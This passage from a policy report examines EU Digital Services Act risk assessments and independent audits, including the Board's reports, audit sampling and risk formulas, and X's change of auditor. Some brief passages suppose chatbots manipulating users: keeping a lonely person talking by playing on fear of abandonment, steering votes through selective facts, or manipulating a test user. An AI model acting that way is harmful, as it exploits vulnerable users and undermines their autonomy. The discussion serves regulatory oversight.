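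ECNL contrasts such claims with the companies' separate transparency reports. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 moderation decisions out of 483,750 complaints, or 51%. TikTok restored about 43% of the items users complained about, while reporting more than 98% accuracy for its automated moderation. The reversal and accuracy figures don't necessarily conflict. People are more likely to appeal when a decision is wrong, so the error rate should be higher among appeals than among all decisions, and ECNL acknowledges that humans may have made some of the original decisions. But a high reversal rate could result from careless moderation or a generous appeals process, and X's low rate could result from accurate labels or a strict appeals process. ECNL criticizes the companies for not discussing this question in their risk assessments.

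### Design features and internal evidence

In *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed the first published reports from 19 services and criticised many of them for concentrating on what users post and neglecting how the product works. Snap spent seven pages on well-being, mostly about harmful content, but did not consider whether features such as Quick Add, which recommended adults to minors, might contribute to unwanted contact. YouTube discussed how its design could lead to behavioural addiction in children and listed screen-time limits among its responses, but did not say whether the limits worked.

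TikTok also presented a screen-time tool as a safeguard. According to KGI, documents from American lawsuits show that TikTok's own teams expected such tools to do little about harmful or problematic use by minors.

KGI has since made this kind of comparison systematically. *Measuring Risk I* compares the 2025 assessments of Meta and TikTok with internal documents from US litigation, and *Measuring Risk 2* (2026) does the same for Snap and YouTube. The documents show that very few people used some of the safety tools that Meta and TikTok had listed as important mitigations. Little of this usage data appeared in the companies' EU reports. The documents are a selective record, because lawyers chose them to help their case, and some may describe older versions of a product. Even so, they are probably the most damaging evidence against the assessments, because they show that the companies had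 measured whether people used these safeguards, even if nobody knew how to measure the safeguards' effects.

The same lesson applies to chatbots. If a developer lists break reminders as its protection against emotional dependence, an assessment should include the share of users who see the reminders, the share who then take a break, and what happens among the heaviest users.

### The Board's yearly reports

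In principle, the Board's yearly report on risks and best practices could turn dozens of incompatible company reports into a common standard.

The Board published its first report on 18 November 2025. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, reads it partly as a political document, written while the US government was attacking the Act as censorship. In the report, the Board repeatedly defended the Act as a protection for free speech and described concerns that recommender systems may promote harmful content because it holds people's attention. On Scott's reading, regulators still depended on the companies to flag potential problems.

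Watolla calls the first report a largely descriptive compilation. It followed the Act's four categories, did not identify which risks were more common in which countries, and listed mitigation measures without assessing whether they worked. Readers usually couldn't trace a claim to a particular source. Watolla thinks the Board should also have examined how companies define systemic risk. X's definition, for instance, focuses on bad actors who misuse the service, which shifts attention away from X's own responsibility.

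Watolla appears to misread the Board's report in criticising it for covering only risks that have already materialised. As proof, Watolla quotes a sentence stating that the report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised". The Board repeats that sentence in its second report, after distinguishing the risk of harm from actual harm. The reports therefore have the opposite weakness, since they discuss possible harms at length but include very little about how often those harms occurred.

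For the second report, adopted on 1 July 2026, the Board used the published assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines, along with audits, transparency data and submissions from outside groups. It included some risks that companies had not identified, if several independent experts had corroborated them. It also grouped mitigation measures by type of service, with a separate section for search engines. *The Digital Services Committee has adopted its second annual report* (2026), a notice from Slovenia's regulator AKOS, mentions programmes that protect public figures from AI-generated scams using their likeness, and tools for adjusting recommendations.

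The Board again declined to name any best practices, although Article 35 requires it to, but promised to identify some in future editions as experience accumulates. It also said that nothing in the report is guidance on compliance or an assessment of any company. Some restraint is understandable while the Commission is investigating several of the same companies, since praise for a measure could later help a company defend it. However, OpenAI, which has to complete its first assessment by January 2027, will find a list of other companies' measures in the report with no indication of which are good enough.

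### Generative AI and attachment to chatbots

Bernard found surprisingly little new material on generative AI in the 2025 assessments, except in Google's. The new material mostly concerned people misusing AI tools, for example to produce fake nude images or impersonate public figures in scams.

A year later, generative AI had become part of how companies assess risk "across all harms", according to Scott and Jahangir, who searched the 2026 reports published by 1 December. AliExpress wrote that AI had made fake reviews harder to distinguish from real ones, and TikTok wrote that it had made illegal content easier to create. TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. It was unclear how many AI-generated videos were on the platform in total, so the number of labels doesn't show how well TikTok detects them.

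X acknowledged that AI can make sexual images of real people cheaper to produce. It referred mostly to images made elsewhere, according to Scott and Jahangir, although the Commission was investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, had generated such images without consent. In the election assessments, companies also looked for the cause outside their own products.

Google's new entries are the most relevant to manipulation. They cover risks connected with people turning to AI when they think about suicide or self-harm, and with growing signs of unhealthy relationships between users and chatbots. These harms can develop over a long series of replies, none of which would look objectionable alone, so there is no single post for a moderator to remove. A chatbot that keeps a lonely person talking by playing on their fear of being abandoned is manipulating them in the ordinary sense, though the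 person may well enjoy it.

The scoring methods would need some adjustment for such a risk. TikTok's use of past volume, for example, works tolerably for content that people report, but a user who has grown dependent on a chatbot has little reason to complain. A company that relied on complaints would therefore give the risk a low probability and have no reason to look for better evidence.

The Board's second report mentions concerns about chatbots and the mental well-being of minors. On elections, it quotes Democracy Reporting International, a civil-society organisation, which found that several chatbots gave inaccurate or invented information about candidates, voting procedures and eligibility, even when asked basic questions with no attempt to trick them. This is good evidence of unreliability but not of persuasion, and the Board's discussion of election risks does not cover chatbots that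 try to change a user's vote. A chatbot could do that using only correct facts, by choosing which ones to mention.

### Own yardsticks and shared guidance

Critics object that a company picks the risks, the scale, the evidence and the level of risk it considers acceptable, which makes the assessment hard to fail. Liberties and EPD fear that the reports will become a "compliance ritual".

The usual reply, that the duty is new and nobody told companies how to carry it out, has some merit. KGI itself attributed the lack of uniformity in the first round partly to the absence of formal Commission guidance, and Liberties and EPD accept that a rigid template could have hidden problems at the start. Researchers are still working on methods. In *Click, Branch, Audit*, Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026) describe the assessment of fundamental rights as "methodologically underspecified" and propose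 a decision tree. An assessor starts with a part of the platform, such as its advertising system, identifies the people and rights affected, and then considers the severity of the interference and any justification for it. They developed the tree using expert workshops of 4, 11 and 20 participants and two imaginary users, which is enough to refine a method but not to show that it would improve a real company's assessment.

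Platforms' risk assessments have improved only modestly with repetition. After three rounds, every platform in ECNL's sample except YouTube had a separate section on fundamental rights, which most had lacked at first, but the evidence in those sections remained thin. Inexperience is also a poor explanation for leaving out figures a company already had, which KGI found by comparing assessments with internal documents.

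Guidance has worked better, at least for children. On 14 July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors online. By the 2026 round of risk assessments, most companies were comparing their practices with the guidelines, according to Scott and Jahangir. Meta described the guidelines as "fully integrated", and Snapchat added the risks of children under 13 gaining access and of criminals recruiting minors. This is the clearest case of the assessments changing in response to a common standard.

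Elections are a counterexample. The Commission issued guidelines on election risks in March 2024, yet Liberties and EPD found no substantive progress in that area by late 2025. Enforcement may explain the difference. The Board notes that the Commission uses the guidelines on minors as a benchmark when it supervises platforms under Article 28, a separate part of the Act specifically about children. Public concern about children online has also been intense, so the guidelines may not be the only reason for progress on protecting minors.

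Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) lists the company's responses to its auditor's recommendations on risk assessment. American politics also seems to have influenced some platforms' reports. Bernard found that YouTube had replaced "misinformation" and "disinformation" with "misleading information", and had dropped the World Health Organization as an example of a reliable medical source. Meta renamed its "hate speech" category "hateful conduct" after relaxing its rules, and said it had assessed the risks of the change beforehand. Bernard cautions that an omission may reflect either a wish for brevity or a change in policy, and it is often unclear from the text which.

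On this evidence, the objection about yardsticks is mostly right, and shared guidance only partly answers it. The guidelines on minors gave companies a list of measures to compare themselves against. That comparison shows whether a company has adopted a measure, but not whether it works. Guidelines on manipulation by chatbots could easily produce the same result, with every developer confirming that it has a policy, a warning and a break reminder. To get better evidence, the Commission would also have to specify how developers measure the effect of their safeguards. For instance, it could require every developer to test its chatbot under the same conditions, with and without the safeguard, and report how often the chatbot discourages users from ending a conversation.

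## How the independent audit works

Companies choose their own scales and evidence when they assess risk, so it matters greatly whether the yearly audit can correct these choices. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the audit, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how auditors must conduct it.

### Hiring and paying the auditor

The company that pays for the audit also chooses the auditor. The auditor must be independent of the company and free of conflicts of interest. Article 37, in the Council of the EU's copy of the Act, adds some specific limits:

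- The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards.
- It must not have audited the company under the Act for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee must not depend on the result.

The limit on other services is fairly broad. The European Commission counts consultancy, training, software development, outsourced content moderation and even a one-off test of a moderation system for the company's internal use. But a firm that audits the company's accounts remains eligible, and the limit doesn't cover unrelated work, presumably including tax advice. The ten-year limit is also long, since an auditor hired in 2023 could stay until 2033. Nothing in Article 37 stops a company from replacing an auditor whose findings it disliked.

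In June 2021, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, the Counter Extremism Project (2021), an advocacy organisation, proposed paying auditors from an industry-wide fund. It also wanted auditors to rotate every few years and auditing to be kept separate from consulting. The final Act contains versions of the last two ideas but not the fund. Companies already pay for the Commission's supervision through a levy, which depends on their number of users and cannot exceed 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. A similar levy could pay for audits, but it would help only if someone other than the company picked the auditor, because the company could still favour a lenient one.

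The auditor needs expertise in risk management and the technical competence to audit algorithms. The audited company has to check this before hiring, and may accept practical experience or academic publications as proof. Few organisations know recommender systems, fundamental rights and formal auditing equally well, so several may share an audit or subcontract parts of it, as long as each is independent. An accounting firm could, for example, bring in a university team that studies recommender systems. In the first round, most major platforms hired one of the Big Four accounting firms, according to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025).

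### Scope and access

The audit covers all the duties in Chapter III of the Act, from the forms for reporting illegal content to the risk assessment. It also covers any commitments the company has made under the Act's voluntary codes of conduct. Each audit period must begin when the previous one ended.

Before the auditor starts work, the company must describe its internal controls, meaning the processes and tests it uses to check its own compliance, and provide current and past measurements from them. It must also explain its algorithms and who makes which decisions. During the audit, it must provide any other necessary data, including personal data, without undue delay, and give the auditor access to its testing environments, staff and premises. In principle, an auditor of a chatbot could therefore read users' conversations if the audit requires it.

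The company may not influence the auditor's choice of methods. The company and the auditor sign an agreement on responsibilities, deadlines and how to settle disputes, and the auditor must attach it to the report so readers can see whether the contract limited the audit's scope.

### Criteria from the company's own benchmarks

Many of the Act's duties are vaguely worded. Article 23, for instance, requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, but gives no number. The auditor needs criteria specific enough to test compliance with such duties, and under Article 10 of the Delegated Regulation it bases them on the benchmarks the company uses to monitor itself.

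Holznagel found some of these benchmarks in Facebook's first audit report. Facebook interpreted "frequently" as at least seven infringements in a year, which led to a 24-hour block, and "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours. Holznagel considers the first benchmark surprisingly generous to offenders.

In Holznagel's view, an auditor may use a company's metrics but not its interpretation of the law. For example, an auditor could count infringements per year, as Facebook does, but decide that three a year already counts as frequent. If the auditor adopted Facebook's interpretation, the audit would only establish whether Facebook follows its own reading of the Act.

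The Delegated Regulation supports this view less than Holznagel suggests. Under recital 16, if a company complies according to its own benchmarks but the auditor has remarks about them, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". An auditor who thinks seven infringements are too many would seemingly have to pass Facebook and add a remark. Holznagel still probably has the better legal argument, because Article 37 requires an audit of compliance with the Act, and a regulation that supplements the Act cannot lower that requirement. Auditors would then comment on benchmarks that are imperfect but lawful, and reach a negative conclusion if a benchmark is too lenient for the Act.

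### When the auditor must test an algorithm

The European Commission distinguishes two kinds of audit work. A "substantive analytical procedure" means assessing information to infer whether the company complies. A "test" means a measurement, experiment or other check. For the imaginary video app whose ranking led teenagers to diet videos, comparing the company's exposure figures from month to month would be an analytical procedure. Creating accounts that behave like teenagers' to see what the app recommends would be a test.

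For every duty, Article 10(5) requires the auditor to at least test the company's internal controls and use analytical procedures to assess compliance. The auditor has to test the algorithm itself only if it has "reasonable doubts" or considers a test necessary. If the video app has an automatic alert for teenagers who see too many diet videos, the auditor must test the alert, perhaps by feeding it an extreme case. But if the alert works and the company's figures look sound, the auditor may never test what the ranking recommends.

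Reasonable doubts can come from the auditor's own judgement, from events during the audit or from outside indications. The outside indications named in the Delegated Regulation include reports by the European Board for Digital Services and guidance from the Commission. Holznagel would add the opening of an official investigation and substantial criticism from outside groups, and asks how an auditor could have no doubts about recommender systems after years of research and whistleblowing. This argument is persuasive for the largest social networks but less helpful for a new type of service. Researchers and regulators have published little about such a service, so the auditor's own scepticism matters more.

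Some of the recitals go further than Article 10(5). Recital 30 states that methods for auditing algorithms "should include tests", without mentioning doubts, and suggests simulated environments and adversarial testing. Recital 25 mentions chat functions based on large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The auditor should first examine the company's controls over these functions, then choose tests according to how robust those controls are. The Commission adopted this text in October 2023, almost three years before it designated ChatGPT.

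### Auditing risk assessment and mitigation

For the risk assessment, the auditor must examine how the company identified its risks, what sources it used, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. The auditor must also judge whether the company rated the probability and severity of the risks appropriately, considered regional and linguistic differences, and correctly identified the new features that needed an extra assessment. In the diet example, an auditor should notice if the company never consulted teenagers or people with eating disorders.

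The auditor checks whether the company considered each kind of mitigation measure listed in Article 35, including the ones it rejected. The auditor must then judge whether the chosen measures are reasonable, proportionate and effective, partly by comparing how the company dealt with each risk before and after introducing them. Liberties and EPD found that the companies' published assessments lacked this kind of baseline. The auditor can also use confidential supporting documents and other companies' reports.

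Holznagel accepts that these instructions are ambiguous, because so many of them concern how the company proceeded that an auditor could conclude that checking the procedure is enough. The wording doesn't really support that conclusion, since most of the questions about procedure come with a question about whether the result was appropriate. If a company followed a careful procedure but still overlooked an obvious risk, the auditor would have to report it.

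### Calculating audit risk

An auditor must reach each conclusion with "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence that it is right. To plan for this, it first estimates the audit risk, which is the risk that it will reach a wrong conclusion. The European Commission requires it to consider three components for each duty:

- Inherent risk is the risk that the company fails to comply because of the nature of its service or of the duty.
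- Control risk is the risk that the company's internal controls don't prevent, or find and correct, a misstatement in what it tells the auditor.
- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses a relevant misstatement too.

Financial auditors often multiply the three:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor of a company's accounts accepts an audit risk of 5%. It sets inherent risk at 1.0, assuming there would certainly be a serious error without controls. It estimates that the controls miss such errors half the time, so control risk is 0.5. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (1.0 × 0.5) = 0.10, which means the auditor's own work may miss no more than one in ten of the errors that got past the controls.

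If 5% of a large set of invoices are wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* invoices includes none of the wrong ones is 0.95ⁿ. The auditor can use this formula to calculate how many invoices it must check to have a given chance of finding at least one that is wrong.

| Control risk | Highest acceptable detection risk | Invoices to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 45 |
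| 1.0 | 0.05 | 59 |

The Delegated Regulation names the components and requires auditors to reduce the risk to a low level, but it sets no percentages and doesn't require this or any other formula. Its definitions also don't quite fit the formula. In a financial audit, all three components concern errors in the accounts. Under the Regulation, inherent risk concerns breaches of the Act, while the other two concern misstatements by the company. These are different problems, because a company can break the law while describing its conduct accurately.

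A bigger problem is that auditors have no good way to estimate the inputs for a harm such as distorted public debate. An auditor of invoices can estimate them from earlier years, because somebody can check whether each invoice was right. There is no agreed test of when public debate is distorted, so there is no record of how often a platform's controls missed it. An auditor who puts control risk at 0.5 is therefore guessing. If the true figure is 0.9, and the auditor's methods miss 40% of the remaining problems instead of 10%, the audit risk is 36% instead of 5%.

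Multiplying the three components also requires care when the company and the auditor rely on the same evidence. If both use user complaints to find distorted debate, both will miss anything users don't notice. The detection risk has to reflect the problems the company has already missed, which are likely to be the hardest to find. The components are still a useful checklist, since using them requires an auditor to explain why it trusts a company's controls, but a precise percentage for this kind of harm would be misleading.

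### Drawing a sample of content

Auditors can't read everything on a platform, so they rely on samples. The company must not interfere in how the samples are chosen, and auditors must justify the sample size and sampling method in their report. Samples must be representative and take account of personalisation and of groups such as minors.

*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how the first 19 sets of reports handled sampling. The accounting firm EY typically checked 25 items when there were more than 250, and at least 40 if it found an exception. If 5% of items were faulty, a sample of 25 would include none of them about 28% of the time. A sample of that size may be acceptable for checking whether a company sends confirmation emails, but it is very small for judging what millions of people see.

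Sekwenz and colleagues regard Snapchat's risk assessment as the best example among the companies. It uses daily random samples to estimate how much content breaks the rules, with a 95% confidence level and a 5% margin of error. If that means five percentage points, a sample of about 385 items is enough. However, if one item in a thousand is harmful, about two in three samples of that size will contain no harmful items.

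In a more thorough method that has been proposed, the auditor takes one sample of what users upload before the company moderates it, and another of what remains afterwards. The auditor divides the content into groups, for instance by language, and samples each group separately. At least two people then classify every sampled item using a codebook written for the particular risk, and a panel of experts settles their disagreements.

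Suppose the video app's owner says it removes most false claims about how to vote. The auditor takes random samples of 1,000 election videos in each of two languages, before and after moderation, and counts the false claims. The counts below are invented.

| Language | Before moderation | After moderation |
|---|---|---|
| German | 20 | 2 |
| Slovenian | 20 | 15 |

The German figures support the owner's statement, but the Slovenian figures don't, because a fall from 20 to 15 could easily be chance. A single random sample from the whole EU would have contained few Slovenian videos and probably hidden the difference. The auditor now has a specific reason to draw a larger Slovenian sample and, if the pattern holds, to reach a negative conclusion on mitigation.

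The auditor also has to show that its classifiers apply the codebook consistently. Simple agreement is a poor measure when violations are rare, because two people who each flagged 2% of videos at random would agree on about 96% of all videos. Sekwenz and colleagues therefore recommend statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

This method could improve the audit of content moderation considerably, though Sekwenz and colleagues did not test it on a platform. It is less suited to ranking, because a video left on the platform might reach ten people or ten million, so the auditor would also need samples weighted by views. The codebook becomes harder to write as the harm becomes vaguer, because people agree less often on whether a video distorts public debate than on whether a polling station closes at eight. The right label can also depend on context.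 Sekwenz and colleagues give the example of "yes, let's do that", which seems harmless until one reads the antisemitic statements before it. This problem would arise constantly in classifying manipulation by a chatbot, and classifiers might need whole conversations as input.

### Opinions and disclaimers

The auditor reaches a conclusion on each of the Act's duties, then gives an overall opinion on them and separate opinions on codes of conduct.

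| | Conclusion on one duty | Overall opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The company complied | Every conclusion is positive |
| Positive with comments | It complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or suggests improvements | At least one conclusion has comments, and none is negative |
| Negative | It did not comply | At least one conclusion is negative |

A single failure makes the whole opinion negative, so the overall opinion is a poor measure of how serious the failures were. Compact (2026), a magazine with contributors from the audit firm KPMG, reports that 19 platforms received negative opinions in the second round, which this rule helps explain. A negative conclusion can also cover partial compliance. The legend in the Google Play audit report (Google, 2025) has separate categories for partial compliance and for problems the company has since fixed, and both count as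 negative.

A pass can be just as ambiguous. X (2025) lists a "positive with comments" conclusion on X's duty to engage in good faith with bodies that settle disputes out of court. X had procedures for such disputes, but the auditor had seen no case in which X had to use them.

If the auditor can't reach a conclusion, it issues what financial auditors call a disclaimer of opinion. Article 37 requires the auditor to explain why, but doesn't list acceptable reasons. In the first round of audits, several auditors cited open Commission investigations, a reason Holznagel considers illegitimate.

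Read literally, the rules would let an auditor give a "positive with comments" opinion overall after issuing disclaimers on the duties to assess and mitigate risk, commenting on one minor duty and passing everything else. A disclaimer also leads to no recommendation, because the auditor makes recommendations only for duties with comments or a negative conclusion. A disclaimer can therefore be more convenient for a company than a negative conclusion, even when the auditor knows less about the company's compliance.

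### Recommendations and publication

An audit recommendation should name specific measures and a timeframe. The company must reply within a month with an audit implementation report. In the Commission's template for this report, the company gives the objectives, milestones and timing of each planned measure, and lists any steps it has already taken.

The audit firm Forvis Mazars pointed out that a draft of the rules didn't specify whether anyone would audit the company's reply to the auditor's recommendations. The final rules partly address this by requiring the next auditor to assess whether the company met its Article 37 duties the year before, including the duty to take due account of the recommendations. If the same firm carries out both audits, it must explain how it has stayed objective. The next auditor also re-examines the duty that the recommendations were about, which is probably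 a better way to find out whether the company's changes worked.

The company has three months to publish the reports. Before it does, it may remove passages that would reveal confidential information, weaken the service's security, undermine public security or harm users. It makes these cuts itself, but has to give the Commission and the national Coordinator its reasons. A chatbot company might cut the prompts that got its model to manipulate a test user, arguing that others could copy them. Outside researchers would then struggle to repeat the test.

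For a newly designated service, the first audit period starts when the special duties take effect, and the auditor must finish its report within a year of that date. The first audit report on ChatGPT is therefore due by about January 2028, and the public may not see it until April 2028.

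## What the first three rounds of audits found and left out

Designated services published their first audit reports in late 2024, a second set in late 2025 and part of a third by 1 December 2026. The auditors' conclusions were more favourable in the second round than in the first. But auditors reached no conclusion on some of the duties most relevant to manipulation, and they seldom tested how a platform's algorithms behaved.

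### Results by round

Albert reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that EY, Deloitte or KPMG audited 17 of the 19 services in the first round. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 23 reports for the second round. The shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published theirs by December 2025.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
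|---|---|---|
| Published reports | 19 | 23 |
| Positive conclusions on single duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative opinion overall | 16 | 19 |

Nineteen services could still receive negative overall opinions because a single failed duty is enough to cause one. If a service receives 50 conclusions, each with an independent 6% chance of being negative, the chance of at least one negative conclusion is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. With an 11% chance for each conclusion, that figure would be 99.7%, so nearly halving the failure rate hardly changes the overall result. Real failures are not independent, but the overall opinion is still a poor way to track progress. Of the other four services, Stripchat received a fully positive opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall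 opinion.

The improvement in individual conclusions also calls for some caution. KPMG audits designated services, including TikTok, so it has an interest in reporting that audits are leading to "steady improvement". Its count is easy to check, though, because the audit reports are public.

A bigger problem is that KPMG's three percentages leave out every duty on which an auditor reached no conclusion, since they add up to 100 in both years. Suppose auditors reach 100 conclusions, of which 72 are positive and 11 negative. The next year they decline to judge five of the 11 failed duties, and nothing else changes. The negative share falls to 6 out of 95, or 6.3%, and the positive share rises to 76%, although no company has improved. KPMG doesn't estimate how much of the reported change came about this way, but X's second auditor did decline to judge duties that the first had found X to be breaching.

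The mix of services also changed, since auditors examined four for the first time in 2025. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024, but it had the highest share of negative conclusions in 2025. Its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the Act, and KPMG applied that conclusion to every duty in the article, so a single lapse could count several times.

Still, some of the progress appears real. In 2024, between 13% and 25% of conclusions on each recommender duty were negative. In 2025 none were, and auditors rarely declined to judge. Results in other areas got worse. The share of negative conclusions on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to their reports of illegal content rose from 15% to 43%.

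KPMG's 2025 figures for the duties closest to manipulation are mixed.

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Examine how own systems influence them, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Mitigate the risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Avoid manipulative design, Article 25(1) | 50% | 30% | 5% | 15% |
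| Protect minors, Article 28(1) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Explain the recommender, Article 27(1) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer a feed without profiling, Article 38(1) | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |

Platforms did well on the recommender system rules, which cover disclosure and user choice. A video app can pass by explaining its main ranking criteria and offering a feed that ignores personal data, even if its default feed keeps showing diet videos to teenagers. Articles 34 and 35 cover that problem, and fewer than half of the audit conclusions on those articles were fully positive.

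Auditors reached only one negative conclusion on manipulative design, which concerned a platform's infinite scroll and time-limited offers. This is an encouraging precedent because an auditor was willing to call an ordinary commercial feature a breach. For other services, auditors mostly recommended better documented procedures for checking designs.

No totals are available yet for 2026. Scott and Jahangir report that the consulting firm FTI found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Only the Commission can force the company to act on the auditor's conclusion.

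### Duties under investigation

Holznagel, who read most of the first-round reports, criticizes the auditors for not auditing duties that the Commission was investigating, copying their audit criteria from the law, testing little, checking the procedure of risk assessments more than the substance, and giving no opinion on algorithmic systems.

The audits left large gaps. EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including the ban on manipulative design, the protection of minors, and the assessment and mitigation of systemic risks. KPMG left out six of TikTok's duties. Albert reviewed all 19 reports on Articles 34 and 35 and found that auditors had issued disclaimers of opinion on those articles for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

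The firms were following shared guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. Its paper advises auditors in many cases not to reach a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that liability also matters, since a firm could face legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicted it.

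One such contradiction concerned X's public archive of advertisements. In 2024 FTI, X's auditor at the time, found that the archive contained the required information, and mainly criticised how hard it was to search. The Commission later fined X, partly because the archive lacked essential data. FTI would have avoided this embarrassment if it had declined to judge the archive.

Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 lets an auditor skip a duty because of an investigation. The company can cut sensitive findings from the public version of the report. Auditors could perhaps justify a gap if a company had refused to cooperate, but EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. The auditors might also have cited the right against self-incrimination, but they didn't, and Holznagel notes that companies have only a limited form of it.

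The coalition's argument also applies only to positive conclusions. EY was concerned about "potentially significant contrary evidence", meaning evidence that Facebook was breaking the law. Such evidence would only reinforce a negative conclusion, so an auditor that has already found a serious failure has no reason to wait for the Commission. An auditor that has found no failure is in a harder position, because the company could use a positive conclusion in its defence. The auditor could still describe its tests and their results, and say which questions remain open.

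Albert points out that if auditors kept issuing disclaimers on a duty until the company had exhausted its appeals, that duty could go without an audit for years. By the second round, the Commission had not formally said whether it accepts this practice.

### X changes its auditor

In December 2023, before FTI began its audit of X, the Commission opened proceedings against the company, partly over its handling of systemic risks. FTI still reached conclusions on X's systemic-risk duties, and it was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on Articles 34 and 35.

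In its report, published as X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*, FTI accepts that X identified the required categories of risk, though late. FTI's negative conclusion on Article 34(2) concerns how X's own systems influence those risks. X's assessment did not make clear whether X had considered recommender systems, content moderation and advertising for each risk. X told FTI that it had assessed its data practices in a separate document, which FTI never saw.

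FTI also objected to how X had scored its risks. For the sale of illegal products, X listed five risks and five controls without connecting any control to a particular risk. It then halved the risk score without explaining how the controls reduced the risk. X treated its policy of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", which leaves more borderline posts online but limits their spread, only as a safeguard. FTI wanted X to also consider the harm these posts could do.

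FTI found that X measured whether its risk mitigation under Article 35(1) worked only by the amount of prohibited content that its systems had missed and users had reported. FTI also could not confirm that X had adapted its algorithms in response to identified risks, and it criticised X for relying on users to state their own age.

FTI's audit was more critical than the others, but not much more technical. Most of its findings on Articles 34 and 35 concern what X had failed to document or measure, and FTI did not measure how X's ranking affected public debate or minors. It had to reduce its planned testing of recommender systems because X's specialists were unavailable. The report is also careless in places. Its summary says that X does not keep the documents supporting its risk assessments, but the detailed section says only that FTI asked for them several times and did not receive them.

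FTI delivered its report on 27 August 2024, according to X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). X refused to carry out the recommendations on Articles 34 and 35, citing the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the duties require, and the chance that FTI's findings would conflict with the Commission's decision. Albert rightly calls this a weak excuse. FTI had asked X to examine how its recommender systems affect each risk and to measure whether its controls work, which would probably have been useful under any reading of the Act.

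X then replaced FTI with BDO, an accounting firm that belongs to the European Contact Group. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers 75 requirements for the ten months to June 2025. BDO reached positive conclusions, with or without comments, on 51 of them. For another 14, X reported that no relevant event had occurred, so BDO looked only at how the procedures were designed. One of these was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. A sceptical auditor might have questioned whether a network of X's size could have had no such users in ten months.

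BDO did not test the remaining ten requirements, which included Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1) and the ban on manipulative design, because the Commission was investigating them. BDO said it had too little documentation of the Commission's reasons and criteria for opening the proceedings to identify all the risks or design suitable tests. This is an odd reason, since an auditor is supposed to measure the company against the Act and can design tests without knowing the Commission's case.

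BDO called its overall opinion "'Negative' (Qualified)" and said that without the ten gaps it would have been positive with comments. The rule BDO quotes in the same report allows a negative overall opinion only if at least one conclusion is negative, and none of BDO's were. X received a negative overall opinion in both years, in 2024 because it had failed some duties and in 2025 because some duties were untested.

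Albert concludes that X picked an auditor it could expect to withhold its opinions. The sequence of events fits that conclusion, but there is no direct evidence of X's motive, and changing auditors can also protect independence. Whatever the motive, the public lost information. FTI found in 2024 that X had no established, repeatable process for identifying dark patterns, and readers of the 2025 audit cannot tell whether X has since introduced one.

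### Copied criteria and light testing

Where auditors did reach conclusions, it is often unclear what standard they applied. In its Facebook audit, EY copied the wording of each duty into the space for audit criteria and sometimes added Meta's own definition of a term. EY and Meta had agreed in their contract that EY would give no "opinions of legal interpretation". Holznagel found no case where EY disagreed with one of Meta's definitions. BDO likewise made X responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks.

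This approach can miss problems, as it did with feeds that don't use profiling. Platforms must offer such a feed, and Facebook and Instagram did. But advocacy groups had complained that the option was "non-sticky", meaning that a user's choice did not last, and EY did not mention the problem. If EY had first asked what counts as a real option, it would probably have checked whether the setting was still in place the next day.

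Holznagel accepts that auditors who interpret the law will sometimes disagree, and sees this as an advantage because their competing readings could help settle what the Act requires. This is plausible as long as auditors explain their readings. FTI did so when it checked X's terms and conditions against the duty to use plain language. It named the readability tests it applied, so X could dispute the choice of tests and another auditor could repeat them.

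Testing was also light. EY said it checked whether Facebook acknowledges reports of illegal content by inspecting "a submission" and finding that Facebook had sent a receipt. Holznagel would have liked auditors to send many reports through different menus and see how the platform handled them, as evaluators did under an earlier German law on illegal content. KPMG found that first-round auditors mostly used "substantive" or mixed testing. In auditing, "substantive" only means that the auditor checked compliance directly instead of relying on the company's controls, and reading a document can qualify.

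Auditors were particularly cautious about risk assessments. For YouTube, EY inspected the scoring criteria, the thresholds and the reasons given for each score. Holznagel could not tell whether EY had questioned any of them or formed its own view of YouTube's risks. Albert found that auditors across the first round likewise mostly checked that a company had a documented process and had linked its risks to mitigation measures.

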